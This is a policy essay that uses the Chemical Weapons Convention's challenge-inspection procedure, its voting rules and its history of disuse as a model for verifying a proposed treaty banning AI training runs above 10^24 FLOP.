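# Chemical Weapons Convention Challenge Inspections as a Model for Faster Findings on Prohibited AI Training

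## The treaty, its organs and the AI question

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty that bans an entire class of weapons and lets an international body check on its members. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. Under Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Members must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons plants they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the treaty from day to day.

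Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site on the other state's territory or under its control. The other state must let the inspectors come. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows this procedure for a draft treaty that would stop large AI training runs. The procedure appeals to treaty drafters because the deadlines for its early stages are set in hours. But governments would still have to decide whether a state had carried out prohibited training, and it is far from obvious that a fast start would lead to a much earlier decision.

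### The three organs

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference elects the Executive Council, appoints the Director-General, and decides what measures to take when a state has broken the treaty. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair delays the vote by 24 hours for further negotiation, after which a decision requires two thirds of the members present and voting.

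The Executive Council is much smaller, with 41 member states, and meets as often as its work requires. Members serve for two years. Ten seats go to Western European and other states, nine each to Africa and Asia, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Eastern Europe, while the last rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 seats go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the governments with the most to lose from intrusive inspection are guaranteed seats. The drafters of an AI treaty would likewise have to decide whether to reserve seats for states with large AI industries.

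Unless the Convention provides otherwise, the Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28, to decide a matter of substance. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. When compliance is in doubt, the Council consults the states involved and can ask the suspected state to correct the problem within a set time. It can also take the case to the Conference. If the case is grave and urgent, the Council must take it directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

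The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, headed by the Director-General, and includes the inspectors. Its members may not take instructions from any government. If inspectors have a doubt about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat must inform the Council. The Secretariat has no vote, so its part in the judgement ends there.

### From suspicion to finding

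Suppose one member's satellites show unusual traffic at a chemical plant in another member state. At this point, the suspicion is only one government's opinion. If that government asks for an inspection, it becomes the requesting state, and the state it suspects becomes the inspected state. The Secretariat's inspectors go to the plant, where Article IX of the Convention confines them to establishing facts relevant to the concern. They then write a factual report that covers what they observed and assesses how much access and cooperation the inspected state gave them.

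In this report, a finding is a formal decision by the treaty's political body that a state has breached the treaty. Article IX of the Convention uses the phrase "factual findings" differently, for the empirical results in the inspectors' report. Inspectors can write these without any government having agreed that a state breached the treaty.

Establishing what a site holds does not by itself establish a violation, because the Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. If inspectors find forty tonnes of a weapons ingredient in a tank, they can report the substance and the amount, but the inspected state may answer that it makes pesticide. Under the Convention, a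 council of governments, some of them friendly to the accused state, then has to judge whether forty tonnes is a believable quantity for a pesticide maker.

Most OPCW inspections are routine. Each member declares its weapons, storage sites and production plants within 30 days of joining, and inspectors then visit the declared sites regularly, leaving monitoring instruments at some of them. These visits test whether a declaration is true, but they are of little help in finding a site that the state left out. A challenge inspection can reach such a site because the requesting state may name any facility or location, declared or not.

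Two other OPCW bodies, both created because of the Syrian war, operate outside the challenge procedure, though they often appear in the news and are easy to mistake for challenge inspectors. The Fact-Finding Mission, which the Director-General set up in 2014, establishes whether a chemical attack took place in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team, which followed a Conference decision of June 2018, identifies who carried out such an attack.

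### Where international commitments on AI stand

No binding treaty bans AI training. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and the diplomacy of late 2026 gives little reason to think this has changed.

The United States and China are the two states that matter most for such a ban. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce plans for a channel through which either side could report a dangerous AI incident, and for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Experts interviewed for Voice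 of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for notifying incidents was possible, but did not expect the two powers to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert. By early December, there seemed to be no report that the November round had taken place.

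Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest the two governments have come to a shared rule. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also noted. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

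The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados in November, called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Even efforts towards a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that the UN has discussed since 2013, recently suffered a setback, which Goldberg discussed with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

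None of this gives an inspector anything to inspect. An incident channel is useful when a government wants to pass on a warning, but it doesn't help against one that is hiding a training run. Working out how a challenge inspection would apply to AI therefore requires borrowing a rule from a treaty that has only been proposed.

### A prohibited training run

The rule comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP.

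Training is the stage at which a computer adjusts an AI model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The size of a training run can be measured by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic it takes. The figure 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. Computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Under the draft, the total is either the number of operations actually performed or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower it by switching to coarser arithmetic.

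The draft treaty defines a training run broadly, to include the first long run on large datasets, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. It sets a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, for training that starts from an already trained model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. The treaty's technical body may authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In the example used from here on, a prohibited training run is one above 10^24 FLOP that has no such authorisation.

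This ceiling is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both training runs would have been illegal. The researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas operations are relatively easy to define and measure.

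Computation also requires physical hardware that inspectors can look for. AI chips are processors designed mainly for training and running AI models. They are expensive, and frontier development needs thousands of them. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, which it rates at 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format. It would prohibit any cluster outside monitored facilities from exceeding the capacity of 16 H100s. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would take a little over two days.

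Given that last figure, a state with a big data centre could finish a prohibited training run before inspectors arrived. The inspectors would then have to search for records of the run, whereas chemical inspectors might still find the chemical itself.

The AI rule, however, looks easier to apply once the facts are established. A chemical case can depend on what the owner meant to do with a substance. The MIRI draft removes the question of intent by presuming that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, meaning an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If inspectors can establish that a run exceeded the limits and had no authorisation, little is left to interpret. An accused state could still dispute the size of the run, for instance by claiming that what looks like one large run was several unrelated small ones. Like the Convention, the draft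 leaves political decisions to states, through a body also called the Executive Council, which initially has only two members, the United States and China.

### The procedure at a glance

The table shows the steps of a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from request to outcome. The times from the inspectors' arrival onward come from the Convention's Verification Annex. "Arrival" here means reaching the point of entry, the airport or port where the inspectors enter the country.

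| Step | Deadline? | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting state files its request | No | – |
| Executive Council may block the inspection | Yes | 12 from receiving the request |
| Director-General notifies the inspected state | Yes | At least 12 before arrival |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter of the site | Yes | 36 from arrival |
| Inspectors gain access inside the perimeter | Yes | 108 from arrival |
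| Inspectors complete their work on site | Yes | 84, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | Yes | 72 from their return |
| Inspectors submit the final report | Yes | 720 (30 days) from the end of the inspection |
| Executive Council reviews the final report | No | – |
| Executive Council makes a finding | No | – |
| Conference considers further measures | No | – |

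## Who can start a case, and why challenge inspections have gone unused

The deadlines for a challenge inspection start only when a member state requests one, and the Chemical Weapons Convention sets no time limit for making the request. A government that suspects a violation also has gentler options, which Article IX lists first.

### Four ways to raise a suspicion

A state can directly question the state it suspects. That state must answer as soon as possible, and within 10 days. The answer must contain enough information to settle the doubt and explain how the information settles it. The two states can also agree to arrange an inspection between themselves.

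Alternatively, a state can go through the Executive Council. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the suspected state has 10 days from receiving it to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply on, so the first round takes about 12 days at most. If the asking state finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council seek a fuller one. The Council can then ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available data and write a factual report. A state that is still dissatisfied can request a special session of the Council. These later steps have no deadlines.

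The state can ask for a special session of the Conference if the doubt remains 60 days after its request to the Council, or sooner if it thinks the matter is urgent. A direct question to the other state does not start the 60 days, so any time a government spends seeking a bilateral answer before it turns to the Council is added to them.

The state can also skip all of this and request a challenge inspection on the first day. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001), Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist, listed China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia among the governments arguing that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation. Article IX says that states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve doubts by consultation, but the same sentence preserves their right to request an inspection. An earlier draft had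 "shall" instead of "should", and the European Union has cited the change to support its view that consultation is optional, according to Greengarden's law student note, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, also thinks consultation is optional, but he grants the opposing argument some legitimacy in his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

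Politically, consultation is harder to skip. In 2002, 28 experts from eight countries worked through a hypothetical challenge inspection at a workshop in Washington. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that they thought many governments would take a request without prior private talks as a "slap in the face". But they also recognized that asking first warns the suspected state, which may then remove the evidence.

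That warning would do more harm in an AI case. In ten days, a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could complete about four prohibited training runs, and an operator could delete the logs in much less time. A drafter should copy the right to go straight to an inspection and state it in a separate sentence, so that no one can interpret it as requiring consultation first. If the treaty keeps a clarification stage, the duty to preserve records should begin when the question arrives.

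### A reply on time

The exchange over Alexei Navalny shows how little a 10-day deadline can achieve. Navalny, a Russian opposition politician, fell ill in Russia in August 2020 and was treated in Germany. That October, the OPCW confirmed Germany's conclusion that he had been poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Russia denied involvement and refused to open an investigation.

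On 5 October 2021, 45 states used the bilateral procedure to ask Russia for a detailed account of its efforts to investigate the use of a chemical weapon on its territory (*EC-98 Item 6g Statement*, 2021). Russia had 10 days to respond (Hennop, *West Pushes Russia for Answers on Navalny Poisoning*, 2021) and answered in two. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe the 235-page answer as a collection of letters to and from the OPCW, previously confidential exchanges between governments, news articles and parliamentary questions from a far-right German party.

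Russia also sent questions. Its ambassador told TASS that they were for Germany, France, Sweden and the Technical Secretariat, and Britain received a request too. The Secretariat replied on 14 October and the four governments on 18 October. Sweden had acted at Germany's request, and it referred the question about the chemical's formula to Germany. The Russian government (2021) accepted that the four governments had answered in time, but called their answers "bereft of substance".

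When the Conference met at the end of November, 55 states issued a joint statement on the poisoning. In *CSP 26 Agenda 9d* (2021), the UK government complained that Russia had made no attempt to answer the four questions. *OPCW* (Quinn, 2021), a summary of the meeting, reports that each side was still dissatisfied with the other's answers. Russia had to provide "sufficient" information, but the bilateral procedure gives no one the authority to decide whether information is sufficient. A state that receives a bad answer can only complain or move to another procedure.

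In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from a poisonous frog. Russia rejected the accusation in a note to the Secretariat (Meduza, *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note*, 2026). Britain repeated the accusation before the Executive Council a month later (UK government, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). None of the five governments appears to have asked for a challenge inspection, and it is unclear what inspectors could have found at a prison two years after Navalny's death.

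An AI treaty could make evasion easier to recognise by listing what a reply must contain, such as the number and location of the suspected state's AI chips, the electricity records of a named building, and the logs of every large computing job between two dates. A reply without these items would count as no reply, and the asking state could check for them in an afternoon. Checking that the logs were genuine would still require an inspection.

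### Nearly thirty years without a request

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection between the Convention's entry into force in April 1997 and December 2026. In 1992, some people expected at least three or four requests a year, according to Robert Mathews in another chapter of the Thakur and Haru volume. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all prepared by holding trial inspections, some with OPCW staff.

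Mutual trust cannot explain why governments made grave public accusations without requesting a challenge inspection. Yet Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, wrote in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* that the absence of requests "only reflects the mutual confidence and trust" between members. He added that nobody had requested a clarification either, although Mathews had earlier reported that a number of states had used the clarification procedures to resolve their concerns. Those procedures probably did resolve some small doubts.

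The United States repeatedly accused Iran of having chemical weapons but never requested a challenge inspection. US intelligence officials told Congress that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, including nerve agents. In 2001, Tucker urged Washington to launch a challenge inspection of a suspected state within a year, or to help an ally do so. In January 2002, John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve such concerns. At the Convention's first review conference in 2003, the United States accused Iran again and also named Sudan. Iran denied the charges throughout.

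The other case is Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013. On 7 April 2018, a gas attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. They aimed 76 of the missiles at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 under a special Council decision and found no breach either time. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah instead of bombing it.

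### Testing the explanations

A requesting state has to supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which may expose an intelligence source. The participants in Tucker's workshop pointed out that the Convention sets no standard of evidence and does not oblige a state to name its sources. But they expected anything told to the Council to leak, and they noted that inspectors would need fairly precise information to know where to look. The risk of exposing a source could well have deterred Washington in the Iranian case, where it had published its conclusion but little of the evidence. That risk explains much less about Syria. Victims and witnesses had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks, and the three governments knew the buildings well enough to hit them with missiles, which also revealed which buildings they suspected.

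The fear of finding nothing fits both cases better. Even a guilty state may pass an inspection if it has moved the evidence or the inspectors go to the wrong place. Asada argues that the public might take such a result as proof of innocence, and that the United States would then find it harder to justify acting alone against the suspect. Washington might therefore prefer to leave Iran under suspicion. A clean report can also weaken an accuser's case, as it did with Barzah. Greengarden uses the two earlier visits to question why the coalition chose that target, though he also suspects that Syria had time to hide things. The first visit took place more than five weeks after the OPCW notified Syria.

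Iran might well have retaliated against a challenge inspection by requesting one in the United States. It responded to the 2003 accusations by accusing the United States of violating the Convention too. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but the Convention contains no such right. An Iranian request could therefore have forced the United States to choose between opening a sensitive site and breaking the treaty. Tucker feared that other countries would copy the exemption, and reported that India and Russia had already taken steps to do so.

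Syria could also have retaliated by requesting an inspection of its own. Greengarden proposes that several states request an inspection jointly, so that none stands out as a target, and he expects the Council to block any Syrian request as frivolous. He may be too confident about that, because blocking an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the Council's 41 members, and Syria's friends could have withheld theirs, as America's could.

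Powerful allies explain the lack of challenge inspections less well than they first seem to. Russia and Iran backed the Syrian government, but they could not have blocked an inspection by themselves. Greengarden counts twelve Council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, one more than the eleven needed to defeat a blocking vote. An ally could still make an inspection less worthwhile by supporting Syria if it turned inspectors away, and by later helping to keep the Council below the 28 votes that a finding requires. Russia, China and India helped Iran mainly by insisting on consultation first.

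Governments also had easier alternatives to a challenge inspection. After Douma, the OPCW sent its existing Fact-Finding Mission, and the Council had already arranged regular visits to Barzah. The United States could accuse Iran in Congress or at a review conference without giving Iran a chance to pass an inspection. The states that questioned Russia about Navalny could publish their questions and Russia's poor answers. None of these alternatives gave inspectors a right to enter any site they chose, but each let a government act on its suspicion at less political risk.

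The availability of substitutes and the fear of a clean report therefore best explain the two cases, though the risk of retaliation also mattered in the Iranian one. Disuse makes the problem worse. Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer the mechanism goes unused, the more politically charged it becomes and the more proof other states will expect from whoever uses it first.

An AI treaty would face most of these difficulties too. Governments would probably be more afraid that an inspection would find nothing, because records and model files are easy to copy elsewhere and erase. Retaliation would be a constant worry if the main parties were the United States and China, since each would have large data centres full of commercial and military secrets. Both would also have alternatives to requesting an inspection, such as export controls, public accusations and cyber operations. If the treaty relied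 on the same kind of accusation as the Convention, years could pass between the first suspicion and the start of the procedure.

### Deterrence or disuse

Supporters of challenge inspections reply that the right to request one can deter cheating even if no state uses it. A government planning a secret weapons plant knows that inspectors could arrive at short notice, and may decide not to build it. According to Asada, developed states have long described deterrence as the main purpose of challenge inspections. Yet Britain, one of their strongest advocates, has also argued that they would deter better if states used them regularly. A long record without any inspections gives a potential cheat good reason to think the chance of one is small.

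The absence of requests could mean either that deterrence works or that states have given up on the mechanism. Public accusations help distinguish between these explanations. If fear of inspection deterred cheating, credible accusations of serious violations should be rare, and a state that made one should be willing to request an inspection. The Iranian and Syrian cases suggest instead that states have given up on the mechanism. Syria is especially strong evidence against deterrence, because chemical attacks continued there after it joined the Convention and became subject to challenge inspections.

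The possibility of a challenge inspection may have had some effect even though the inspections have gone unused. India and South Korea declared chemical weapons stockpiles under the Convention after many years of denying that they had any. They may have feared that an inspection would expose a false declaration, although they may have had other reasons to disclose the stockpiles.

Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. Planning papers might show that officials cancelled, split up or moved a project because they feared a challenge inspection, or that nobody mentioned the possibility. The files of the Assad government, which fell in December 2024, could help if they survive, but they would reveal nothing about states that never started a programme.

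### Who should be able to start an AI case

A book by Busch and Pilat, reviewed by NDU Press (2018), criticises the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for leaving options such as challenge and special inspections unused. The reviewer answered that member states might not want the agencies to go that far. The OPCW's staff could not have requested a challenge inspection anyway, because Article IX gives that right only to states. An AI treaty could keep that rule, let its own secretariat start a case, or make certain events trigger an inspection automatically.

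One reason to let states make accusations is that their intelligence services are the most likely to discover a hidden data centre, and only their governments can decide whether to act on what they know. Another is that a named accuser has to take responsibility for its charge, while the secretariat stays neutral and keeps the trust of both sides. The obvious objection is that no state has used the right to request a challenge inspection under the Convention.

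Drafters could make inspections easier to request by letting states ask for one without alleging a breach. Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections of this kind, open to any state, in 1989. The idea failed because developing countries objected that these were too much like challenge inspections and would bring more inspectors to their factories. By 1994, European states had adopted something similar for military activities. Their 1986 Stockholm agreement had required a state requesting an inspection to have a doubt about compliance and give its reasons. They later dropped those conditions, which Asada attributes to requests having become routine. He suggests that members of the Convention could begin the same way, with one state requesting an inspection of a friendly state over a technical question.

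An AI treaty could go further and give every party a small number of inspections each year that need no stated reason. Drafters would have to include them from the start. Asada doubts that members of the Convention would accept new inspections now without getting something in return.

The IAEA offers the closest model for a secretariat that can act alone. In 1991, it discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme at undeclared installations, in the same complex as sites its inspectors had visited. Its model Additional Protocol of 1997 introduced "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the information they hold, without having to suspect a breach. In 2000, South Africa proposed a similar measure for the OPCW, a purely technical exercise between the routine inspection and the politically loaded challenge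 inspection.

A secretariat for an AI treaty could apply this to chips. If a country had declared 50,000 AI chips and its data centres seemed to hold only 46,000, the staff could visit to look for the missing 4,000. No government would need to expose a source or fear retaliation.

But a secretariat can be timid too. It depends on its members for money, and Tucker reported in 2001 that a budget crisis threatened to cut the OPCW's industry inspections from 140 a year to 25. Greengarden quotes a former US official who feared that finding nothing in Syria would help Russia discredit the OPCW. Some governments would object on principle. India has compared a challenge inspection to entering another person's house and said it should not become a casual habit. A treaty that gives the secretariat this power should therefore also guarantee the money to use it.

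**Automatic triggers.** The treaty could list events that require an inspection, as a proposal from Uppsala does for AI. These could include a monitoring device in a data centre going silent for more than an hour, or a building drawing far more power than its declared work requires. Nobody would have to make an accusation, so the delay between suspicion and request would almost disappear. Countries would also have little reason to retaliate, because the same events would trigger an inspection in every country.

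Automatic triggers work only where there is something to measure, so a state that hid its chips in an unregistered building would not set one off. Parties would also argue over the thresholds, because a low one would send inspectors to innocent operators after every technical fault, and a cheat would know from a high one how much it could do unnoticed.

Combining all three is probably best. Automatic triggers should cover registered chips and monitored data centres, where the evidence is numerical and a quick visit is a small burden. The secretariat should be able to follow up discrepancies that the triggers don't cover. States should keep the right to demand an inspection anywhere, because they may be the only ones to learn of a hidden site.

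## The Executive Council's twelve hours to block an inspection

A state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General starts preparing the inspection while the Council considers whether to stop it. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council's deliberations must not delay the inspectors. The inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the Council's 41 members vote to block it within 12 hours.

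### Filing the request

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists what a request must contain:

- the state to be inspected, and the host state if the site lies in a different country, as a foreign military base does
- the point of entry
- the size and type of the site
- the suspected breach, including the treaty provisions at issue, the circumstances, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
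- the name of an observer

The observer represents the requesting state but may come from a third country. The inspected state can refuse the observer, and the final report then records the refusal.

The Director-General must acknowledge the request within one hour and check it immediately against the list. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state supply it, and preparations begin once the request is complete. A state can ask beforehand whether the Secretariat has inspectors ready, without naming the country it suspects. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary, explains that if the inspectors are busy, the state can hold back its request instead of joining a queue and risking a leak.

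An AI treaty could copy this list with few changes. A request might name a country and an airport, describe the site as a data centre that draws about 15 megawatts, and allege an unauthorised training run above 10^24 FLOP. It should also give the dates of the suspected run, because inspectors would otherwise have to search years of computing records.

### Voting without knowing the site

The list deliberately omits the location. The requesting state need only supply it in time for the Director-General to pass it on 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. It must be as exact as possible, ideally with coordinates to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres on the ground. The Council receives the location at the same time as the inspected state.

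The Council may therefore have to vote before it knows which site the inspectors will visit. Suppose a request arrives at nine on Monday morning and the inspectors plan to land at nine on Thursday morning. The Council's power to block the inspection expires at nine on Monday evening, but it may not learn the location until nine on Wednesday evening.

This delay makes it harder for the inspected state to clean up the right building. But, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site points out, a state on the Council sees the request as soon as it comes in, while a state outside the Council may hear nothing until 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The United States, for instance, will always have a seat under an agreement within its regional group. In the example, a Council member would have three days' warning of an inspection but would not know the location for most of that time.

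This early warning would do more harm under an AI treaty. The United States and China would surely both sit on the treaty's council, and a government that knew only that an inspection was coming could order every suspect data centre to delete its logs the same day.

Drafters could fix this by sending the request to the council only when the Director-General notifies the inspected state, and starting the council's 12 hours then. The inspected state would get no early warning, and the council would know the site before it voted. This would not delay the inspection, because the council's 12 hours would run during the 12 hours' notice that the inspected state already receives. The secretariat would sometimes prepare for an inspection that the council then stopped, but that is a minor drawback. A preservation duty should start at the same time.

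### Counting the votes

The Council may block a request only if it considers it frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. A request to inspect a nuclear reactor for nuclear weapons, for example, would be clearly beyond its scope. Thin evidence does not by itself put a request in any of these categories, so a member that only wanted better proof would have no proper ground for voting to block it.

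Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which rounds up to 31 votes. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to block it, whether they support it, abstain, are absent, or fail to get instructions from their capitals in time.

The requesting state and the inspected state may attend the meeting but may not take part in the decision. The threshold is still three quarters of *all* members, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members do not vote to block it. If both states sit on the Council, they count toward those 11, and the requesting state needs only nine others not to vote to block.

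The regional distribution of seats makes it easier for some states than for others to prevent the Council from blocking an inspection. Suppose the United States requests an inspection of an Asian state, and both are on the Council. If the other nine members of the Western group don't vote to block, the remaining 30 members will fall one vote short even if they all vote to stop the inspection. An African state that requested the same inspection with the support of its own nine-member group would also need one member from another region not to vote to block.

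Asada, in Thakur and Haru, calls this a "red light" formula because the Council can stop an inspection but does not need to approve one. He concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. To block it, opponents must persuade 31 governments that the request is frivolous, abusive or out of scope. The requesting state does not have to persuade anyone that its suspicion is sound, so it can keep more of its intelligence secret. If it needed votes in favour, undecided members would ask to see evidence such as satellite pictures.

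No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the Council would behave in a real case. Mathews, writing in the same volume, mentions an OPCW exercise that simulated the whole process, from the request and a special session of the Council to the final report.

### How governments arrived at the rule

On 18 April 1984, US Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the Convention. The draft proposed short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse. Smithson recalls in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that the proposal shocked other governments, because countries then monitored arms control agreements only from a distance, with satellites and intelligence. The first disarmament agreement with even routine on-site inspections was the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, three years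 later.

The American position became known by the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal", which a U.S. Army article called ominous. The draft itself referred to unimpeded access to places under government control, and a state-run economy had many more of these than the United States did. The Soviet Union and some American allies objected that the inspections were too intrusive.

The Soviet Union then came to accept intrusive inspections, while the United States retreated from its own proposal. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that opposed the treaty, later complained that, to speed up the negotiations, the United States had given up its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections.

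The remaining dispute was over who should decide whether an inspection took place. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Executive Council to decide in each case. The United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The compromise allowed the Council to vote only to stop an inspection, with a high threshold and very little time. The commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site acknowledges that this combination could make an inspection difficult to stop.

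Seats on the Council were part of the same bargain. The Conference on Disarmament recorded that the chairman of the negotiating committee held consultations on challenge inspections alongside others on the Council's size, composition and decision-making. In the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), he wrote that the main provisions on challenge inspections had to be read in light of the Council's composition and powers. Governments still disagreed about some details of the inspections that June, and he supplied his own solutions where they could not agree. A treaty that copied the three-quarters rule without considering how seats are allocated would therefore leave out part of the bargain.

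### The deadline and the default rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, has the opposite, "green-light" rule, under which an inspection needs the Executive Council's approval. Article IV gives the 51-member Council 96 hours to decide on a request, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. An inspection would therefore be blocked if 22 members abstained or were absent, whereas 22 absences from the Chemical Weapons Convention's Council would guarantee that it went ahead.

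The test-ban treaty makes it hard to start an inspection, but its voting rule favors continuing one that is under way. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it.

Both treaties combine a deadline with a default rule for what happens if the council cannot agree. The default rule produces speed that is easy to mistake for an effect of the deadline, so it helps to imagine each without the other.

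The 12-hour deadline removes uncertainty about whether the Council will cancel an inspection later. If the Chemical Weapons Convention kept its red-light rule but had no deadline, inspectors would still leave promptly, because they would not have to wait for the Council's deliberations. But 31 Council members could recall them at any time. The inspected state would then have a reason to delay the inspectors at the entrance while its allies gathered votes. Even a cooperative government might hesitate to open a sensitive building for an inspection that could be cancelled the next day.

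If the Council instead had 12 hours to approve the inspection by its usual two-thirds majority, the requesting state would need 28 votes in that time. Many ambassadors would not have instructions by then, and others would prefer not to offend the inspected state, so the most likely result would be a quick refusal. A six-hour deadline would make a refusal even more likely, whereas under the red-light rule it would make an inspection more likely.

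Changing the default rule can reverse the result even if no member changes its position. Suppose 20 members favour an inspection, eight oppose it, and the other 13 do not vote. Under the red-light rule, the inspection goes ahead because blocking it takes 31 votes. Under a green-light rule that requires 28 votes, the inspection does not go ahead, because only 20 members voted for it.

The default rule also determines whether the vote delays the inspection. Under the Convention, the 12 hours can run while the inspectors pack and fly, so the vote need not delay their arrival. A green-light vote has to finish before the inspectors can enter the country. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at half its peak speed could complete about a fifth of a prohibited training run in 12 hours, and one full run and most of a second in the 96 hours that the test-ban treaty allows.

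Someone drafting an AI agreement who copied only the 12-hour deadline would leave out the more important part, the red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to block it. The treaty would still produce inspections if the Council had 24 hours to block them, but it would often produce none under a green-light rule, which would require the Council to approve each inspection within 12 hours.

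### Espionage or obstruction

The case for a green-light rule is stronger for AI than it was for chemicals. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its training methods and its customers' data, and a rival government could invent a suspicion to get inside. It could also file repeated requests to disrupt the company's work. The Convention caps routine inspections at many industrial sites at two a year, but it sets no limit on how many challenge inspections a state may request or receive.

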